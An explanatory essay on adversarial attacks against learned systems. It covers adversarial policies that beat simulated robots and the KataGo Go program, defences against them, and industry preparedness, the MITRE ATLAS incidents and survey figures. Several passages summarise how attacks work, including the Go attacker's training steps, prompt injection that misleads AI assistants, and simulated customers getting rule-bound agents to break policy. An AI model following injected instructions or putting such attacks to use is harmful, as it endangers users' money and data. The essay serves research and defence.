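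In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. But if the victim's policy is fixed, as it usually is after deployment, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like the learned attackers that altered observations:

sₜ₊₁ ∼ P(sₜ, aₜ, vₜ), with vₜ ∼ π_v(sₜ)

Here a is the attacker's action, v is the victim's, and π_v is the victim's policy. The attacker learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. This requires many practice games but no access to the victim's weights.

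An opponent can beat one particular victim without being good at the game. Suppose a victim plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, and trial and error would soon find this strategy. But it loses every round to anyone who always plays scissors.

### Robots that win by lying down

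Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or older versions of themselves and their opponents. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacking agent trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either. In sumo, where a player who falls loses, the adversarial player knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims it did worse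 than an ordinary opponent.

The victims were not simply thrown by unfamiliar behaviour. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. To find out what the attacker was exploiting, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
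|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The runner needs to see an ordinary blocker to dodge it, but does far better against the adversarial blocker when it can't see that blocker. So the adversarial blocker wins because its posture disrupts the runner's network, and it hardly obstructs the runner physically.

Attacks were much less effective in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 joint positions instead of 24). That may be right, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

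Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only this way lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers, so the researchers also tried training against a mixture of both. New adversarial blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. But they had to trip the runner up to win, which suggests that the extra training had given some protection against being confused.

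### A superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A connected group of stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group.

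KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. They trained their attacker as follows:

1. Start with a random network for the attacker and an early, weak version of KataGo as the victim.
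2. Play games between them, and train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or give it more visits.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers added a hand-written rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a second attacker with a completely different method, which also worked without the patch:

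| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attack used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. But the attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

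Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. People had much more success using the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Others have since used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one.

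### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. But it typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

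David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times. Information about each of these empty points spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network has no way to detect that it has already counted the same point. A ring on the verge of capture would then look very safe.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape matters. They changed one stone in a real position, which broke the ring but didn't change the best next move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove that the network is counting twice.

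Search can correct the error if it looks far enough ahead. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move. But attackers trained against more search learned to set longer traps. In games they won against a low-search KataGo, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 8.4 moves in games won at 10 million visits. In five positions from games played at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

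### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo's developers had fixed some earlier weaknesses by hand, such as by giving the network the result of a separate calculation for a common pattern called a ladder. For rings, they used a form of adversarial training. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, have started from hand-picked positions with a ring attack under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

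The hand-picked positions protected KataGo completely against the original attacker. However, a retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 91% at 512 visits with a new trick. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attackers to the training data, and by May 2024 their win rates at the same settings had fallen to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

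Their second defence automates this contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. After the last round, KataGo rarely lost to any of the earlier attackers with at least 16 visits, but the next attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of games to the version it had started from.

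The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo and most of the other programs that had lost to ring attacks used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the board and so might have trouble with large shapes. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and won two of three games against professionals.

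| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

All three new attackers in the table used rings. They varied the ring's size, position and the stones inside it, but these changes make little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to handle the particular rings they had trained on without learning what the rings have in common. The result for the transformer makes convolution an unlikely cause. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, had suspected convolutions but withdrew the idea and suggested that the attacks delay the collapse beyond what the network can foresee. The longer traps that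 Wang and colleagues measured fit this suggestion.

The defences did make successful attacks require more computing. One attacker, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the computing spent on the nine-round defence, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More rounds might have helped, but training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, and some attackers got stuck during training. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand a learned attacker, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the robot's losses may stop improving, leaving the robot robust only to weak attacks. Its method also rewards the attacker for causing safety failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster approach, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

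According to KataGo's training site, the project began using transformers to generate its training games in August 2026, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The developers switched because transformers are stronger and more efficient. These networks are presumably much better players than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, but great strength did not protect earlier versions of KataGo. Good results against old attackers would not show that the new networks can resist attack either, because each defended version of KataGo did well against old attackers and then lost to a new one.

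### How self-play leaves gaps

Self-play resembles adversarial training in that the agent always has an opponent trying to beat it. An idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can fall short of this. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that trains only against its latest copy may learn to answer rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. It beats its previous version every time but never gets better overall. Playing against a mixture of all past versions would push it towards choosing each option a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

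KataGo beats professionals, the ring attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the ring attacker. Some researchers had expected this problem to fade in games like Go as players get stronger, since a better player usually beats a worse one.

A flaw that both players share is especially hard to find through self-play. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy that owns the ring doesn't defend it, and the opposing copy doesn't attack it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the rating. Rings are also rare in normal play, so the network has few chances to correct the rating. The ring attacker started from a random network, so it did not inherit KataGo's misjudgement, and it received a reward whenever a capture worked.

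Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause for a similar reason, although they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. One possible remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft. Other methods look for strategies that are hard to exploit, and have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego. But playing well is not evidence of robustness, so these programs would need to be tested with the same kind of attack before anyone could call them safer.

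### Driving, trading and negotiation

Go suited the attackers because they could run a private copy of the victim and lost nothing when an attempt failed. The ring attacker played about a million games against that copy. At one attempt a minute, day and night, a million attempts against a trading system would take almost two years, and the attacker would pay for the failures. Attacks on real products are therefore most plausible when the attacker has a copy of the software or a good simulator, as with an open-source driving system, or can reuse an attack that works on a similar system.

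Driving also differs from Go in that one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task. Anderson's pedestrians, for example, hold up cars that always slow down for them. No policy can prevent every crash if another driver is determined to cause one, so a carmaker can't count every loss as a fault in the controller.

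Tseng and colleagues offer a more useful standard, human robustness. An agent fails it if, at some moment, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better without hindsight. A car would fail if it swerved because another vehicle was weaving in an odd but harmless way, but not if it couldn't avoid being deliberately rammed. The humanoid experiments make failures like the swerve believable, but they don't show how common these would be in a car, whose controller has learned from different data and may have separate safety checks.

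Trading is closer to Go, since one trader's profit over a short period is often another's loss. An attacker's orders appear in the victim's data, and a pattern of orders could have the same effect as the blocker's strange posture. But the attacker can't alter other traders' orders, and in a busy market controls only a small part of what the victim observes. If Gleave and colleagues are right that attacks are easier when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes, an agent would be more vulnerable in a thinly traded market than in a busy one.

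*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the attack to settings with several parties, using agents that are not the victim's opponents. A defence built to resist tampering with the environment had no effect on this version of the attack.

The nearest evidence on negotiation comes from language-model agents that must follow a business's rules when dealing with customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested such agents against simulated customers who knew the rules and planned how to get round them. Given four attempts, these customers succeeded more than 80% of the time, even against the best defence. The customers used planning instead of reinforcement learning, and getting an agent to break a rule differs from bargaining over a price. The result still suggests that a business should limit how many times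 one customer can retry.

A business can also keep changing the agent, since the attack relies on the agent staying the same. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the agent while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. A trading firm could do this fairly easily, but a carmaker has to test each new version for safety before release, so its cars will keep the same policy for weeks or months at a time.

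## How much the threat has grown, and how organisations have prepared

Learned models now run in many more products, and in more powerful roles, than they did in 2020. Researchers publish thousands of papers a year on attacking and defending them. Still, few criminal attacks on such models have been publicly documented, and many of those needed no adversarial examples.

### More systems to attack

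Around 2020, most companies used learned models behind the scenes. *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 talk at the Black Hat security conference, covered attacks on recommendation engines, trading platforms and email filters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, including banks, healthcare organisations, government bodies, a publisher and a food processor. Sixteen built their machine-learning models with public toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten relied on cloud services such as Amazon's or Google's, and only two built everything themselves. An attacker who finds a weakness in a shared cloud model can use it against every customer of that service.

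In June 2020, when many organisations were still experimenting with AI, the research firm Gartner (2020) forecast that 75% of organisations would move from piloting AI to operating it by the end of 2024.

Language models have since joined these older systems without replacing them. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes AI systems that run business processes, make decisions and deal with customers.

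Reinforcement learning has reached the public mostly through language models. In 2020 its best-known successes were in games and simulations. Developers now use it to train the models behind chatbots and agents, but driving systems trained with it are still mainly used in research.

The most important change for attackers is that a wrong output can now do more damage. A spam filter that fails only lets a message through, but the personal agents sold in 2026 can read a user's email, browse the web and buy things through connected accounts, so a wrong output can send money or private files to a stranger. These agents may also follow instructions hidden in an email or web page, because language models do not reliably separate the text they are reading from their user's commands.

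### Thousands of papers that few developers read

Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 references about adversarial machine learning on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, from 2021 to July 2024, or about 260 a month. The count covers the whole field, including defences. They give no comparable figure for earlier years, so the count does not show how fast the field has grown.

Little of this research reaches the people who build models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Several found research papers hard to understand or to apply to a real product, and several had heard of the subject only through podcasts, blogs or social media. Three had come across it at university. Each of them could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail.

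### What the incident records contain

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, publishes ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists techniques an attacker could use and describes cases in which someone used them. It had 13 cases when it opened in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021), 33 in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) and, according to the training company EC-Council, 57 in mid-2026.

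MITRE added 20 cases in the first four years and 24 in roughly the next ten months. Some of this increase must come from better collection of cases. Cunningham and Dotter describe a simpler way to submit them, a switch to monthly releases, and help from 16 companies, including Microsoft, Siemens and JPMorganChase.

EC-Council calls all 57 "real-world" cases, which is misleading. The data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) labels each case as either an exercise, in which researchers showed that an attack works, or an incident, in which somebody did it for real. Of the twelve cases numbered 25 to 36, all added in 2025, eight are exercises and four are incidents. Three of the eight exercises used hidden instructions to mislead an AI assistant. The four incidents differ in whether the attackers exploited anything a model had learned:

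| Incident | What the attackers did | Did they exploit learned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to cloud language models | Used stolen credentials and set up a way to pass the access on to other criminals | No |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Hid ordinary malware in model files, which ran when someone loaded them | No |
| Altered phishing pages | Edited company logos by hand to get past an image classifier | Yes, but other parts of the filter caught the pages |
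| ProKYC | Sold a tool that makes fake documents and selfie videos to pass identity checks | Yes, by imitating a genuine customer |

A company can deal with the first two using ordinary security measures, such as protecting its passwords and refusing file formats that can run code. These attacks can still be expensive. The researchers who discovered the stolen access estimated that misuse of a single model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

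The split shows that the total of 57 greatly overstates the number of crimes. It does not show how common real attacks are, because twelve cases are a small sample and MITRE chooses cases that are instructive.

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. Searching published research for weaknesses in AI models is rated "demonstrated", because MITRE has evidence of testers doing this but no record of a real attacker doing it.

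A few crimes do involve a model's learned behaviour. Besides the Tay chatbot, Mink and colleagues cite attackers who poisoned malware detection at VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it flagged harmless files. Others fooled face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group and impersonated its customers. The mass copying of language models is probably the largest known example.

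Other cases are harder to classify. ATLAS describes a man who claimed unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and sent each licence to the verification company ID.me with a selfie. The software correctly matched the selfie to the licence photograph but accepted the forged licence as genuine, and some of the claims went ahead.

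Some attacks are surely missing from the records, because companies cannot report the ones they do not notice. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed said they monitored their models for adversarial attacks.

Surveys produce much higher figures. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 32% said they had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months, and 29% an attack on the infrastructure behind their generative AI applications. The first figure could include anything from serious data theft to a customer trying to make a chatbot swear, and the second could include ordinary break-ins. The survey also found that 62% had experienced an attack using deepfakes, but a faked phone call to an accountant, for example, uses AI without targeting an AI system.

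### A forecast that nobody can check

Gartner's e-book *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) forecast that through 2022, 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples against AI systems.

The forecast depends on what counts as an AI cyberattack. The same page of the e-book also discusses criminals who use machine learning to write convincing phishing emails. Suppose there were 300 attacks on models in a year and 700 phishing campaigns written with AI. If both kinds count, attacks on models make up 30% of the total. With 70,000 phishing campaigns and the same number of attacks on models, the share falls to about 0.4%.

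Gartner's later survey seems at first to support the forecast. According to SC Media, Gartner reported in October 2022 that two in five organisations had suffered an AI security or privacy breach, and that one in four of those breaches was an adversarial attack. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* gives more exact figures: 41% of organisations had an incident, 60% of the incidents were data compromises by an insider, and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure.

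Although close, the 27% and the forecast of 30% measure different things. The 27% is a share of all AI security incidents, including leaks by employees, and an attack on infrastructure need not involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. SC Media presented the 30% forecast as a finding about 2022, and VentureBeat repeated it without the end date. The forecast was a reasonable warning that attacks on models would matter, but it is not evidence that they became common.

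### What organisations said about their defences

Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, interviewed a model developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. These organisations should have been better prepared than most, because 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and all 28 knew the standard methods for developing secure software. The study included no start-ups.

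Even so, 22 of the 25 organisations that answered the question did not secure their machine-learning systems and said they lacked the right tools. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25 of 28. The 25 probably comes from adding the three that did not answer to the 22, though the authors may have confused the number that answered with the number that lacked tools. The fair figure is 22 of 25, or 88%.

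Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most:

| Most feared attack | Choices |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These votes add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The final version of the paper, from March 2021, still contains the error, but one extra vote cannot change which attack came first.

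The researchers suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay. One financial company worried that its system might start recommending inappropriate products. No organisation chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because none made cars or drones. The ranking therefore reflects the organisations' businesses and the stories they had heard, and is weak evidence of which attacks were most likely.

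Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was more concerned about targeted phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the makers of toolkits such as TensorFlow had already tested them against these attacks, and some cloud customers expected their provider to handle the problem. But a toolkit cannot make a model robust if the developer trains the model in the ordinary way.

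Mink and colleagues found much the same three years later. Nearly half of their 21 interviewees had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers recruited the interviewees through a freelancing website and warn against generalising from so few people, so the result does not show that preparedness fell after 2020.

Their interviews are more useful for explaining why so little had happened. Managers and clients almost never asked for protection against these attacks. Compulsory security courses covered passwords and phishing but not models. Machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other, and it was often unclear who was responsible for protecting a model. Only one person, who worked on military intelligence, remembered being assigned a task that explicitly included the threat, and even that person's team usually had to raise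 the subject with its clients.

Some of this neglect may be sensible, since a company with a limited budget has good reason to fix basic problems such as weak passwords first. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a questionnaire study of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than other kinds.

Researchers are still trying to establish what organisations do about these attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) used interviews modelled on the 2020 study to examine whether current security policies cover them, and whether time, money and ethics influence what companies adopt. But these studies differed in their participants and questions, so finding out whether preparedness has improved would require asking a comparable group of organisations the same questions again.

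### Catalogues, guidance and red teams

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, which had warned about the Cylance antivirus flaw the year before, published a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. Its notices usually concern particular products, which their makers can patch, but this one concerned the method used to train nearly every neural network, so customers had no patch to install.

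Kumar and colleagues wanted the software industry to treat attacks on models as it treats other security problems. Their example was Microsoft's response to the Code Red worm of 2001, which spread through a single faulty line of code. In early 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and then built security checks into every stage of its work. Kumar and colleagues report 45% fewer vulnerabilities in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000.

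For machine learning, they proposed keeping logs that reveal attacks, running attacks automatically before each release, giving every weakness a number and a severity score, and preparing plans for responding to an incident. These measures would help a company notice attacks and limit the damage. They are less likely to bring reductions like those in Windows, because a developer can't fix an adversarial example by correcting a single line of code, as a programmer can with a faulty line in ordinary software. Training on known attacks may also leave a model open to slightly different ones, as happened with KataGo.

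One of their proposals has largely been carried out. They asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that security teams use for ordinary hacking. MITRE and Microsoft released a first "threat matrix" in October 2020, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, and it became ATLAS the following year. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK gained techniques that target or use AI in October 2026, so analysts who never open a specialist catalogue may now come across them.

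Red teams, which attack an organisation's own systems to test them, have also become more common. Kumar and colleagues could name only Facebook as having an AI red team. ATLAS now describes several red-team exercises. In one, the testers entered a network through a valid account, took the model and its training data by conventional means, built adversarial examples on their own computers, and successfully attacked the live service with them. A company that tested only its network, or only its model, could miss this combination. Cunningham and Dotter describe ready-made procedures that let defenders stage attacks on their own chatbots.

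The NIST guidance gives engineers a common vocabulary and lists defences with their limits. It is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the system is used. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, also warn that most defences are supported by tests instead of proofs and may fail against new attacks. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still have a vulnerable product.

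Governments have begun to consider the military consequences. The British foreign ministry commissioned RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 29 September, which uses five scenarios to examine attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It concludes that such attacks may favour the attacker, and that the mere belief that a country's AI is vulnerable may lead allies and enemies to take its defences less seriously.

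The study's most convincing concern is that if a targeting system misidentifies a ship, the system's operators may not know whether an enemy deceived it or it made a mistake. They might retaliate against a country that did nothing, or overlook a real attack. The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share communication systems, because an attack on conventional forces could look like an attack on nuclear ones.

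RAND recommends fallback systems, reviews after each serious incident, and agreed ways for rival governments to contact each other in a crisis. Most of these measures would also help with ordinary malfunctions, which is a good reason to adopt them before anyone knows how likely such attacks are. The scenarios show how a crisis could develop, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a military AI system in this way.

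### Why attackers prefer simpler methods

Many security professionals think researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks. The 2020 Black Hat talk criticised the debate for narrowing to gradient-based attacks on pictures of muffins and chihuahuas. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this case at length, with evidence that "actual attackers use simple tactics", in the words of its conference poster.

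The altered phishing pages in ATLAS come from their work. The filter caught those pages because it checked signs other than logos, such as password forms, so a more sophisticated attack on the logo classifier would not have got them past it.

Cost is another reason to keep an attack simple. Suppose a criminal earns $500 from every phishing page that gets past a filter. Editing a logo by hand costs $20 a page and works one time in ten, for an average profit of $30 a page. A gradient-based attack costs $2,000 to develop and then works nine times in ten, which brings in an average of $450 a page. The criminal must use it on at least five pages to earn more than by hand editing. If the company changes its filter after three pages, the criminal loses money.

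The main reply is that an attack can be simple and still exploit what a model has learned. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the NIST guidance, said in NIST's announcement of an earlier edition that most of these attacks are "fairly easy to mount" and need little knowledge of the system. She gave the example of poisoning a model with a few dozen training examples. The tape on the speed-limit sign and the video-game text that got malware past Cylance's filter also did not require computing gradients. The two sides are closer than they seem, since Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the 2025 NIST guidance.

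Sophisticated attacks also work on commercial products when someone makes the effort. In an ATLAS exercise against Kaspersky's antivirus software, researchers used the gradients of a substitute model to alter malicious files. Most of the altered files then got past the product's machine-learning detector.

As AI agents learn to design such attacks, the attacks become cheaper to develop and therefore more attractive. If an agent cut the development cost in the phishing example from $2,000 to $200, the gradient-based attack would earn more than hand editing, starting with the first page.
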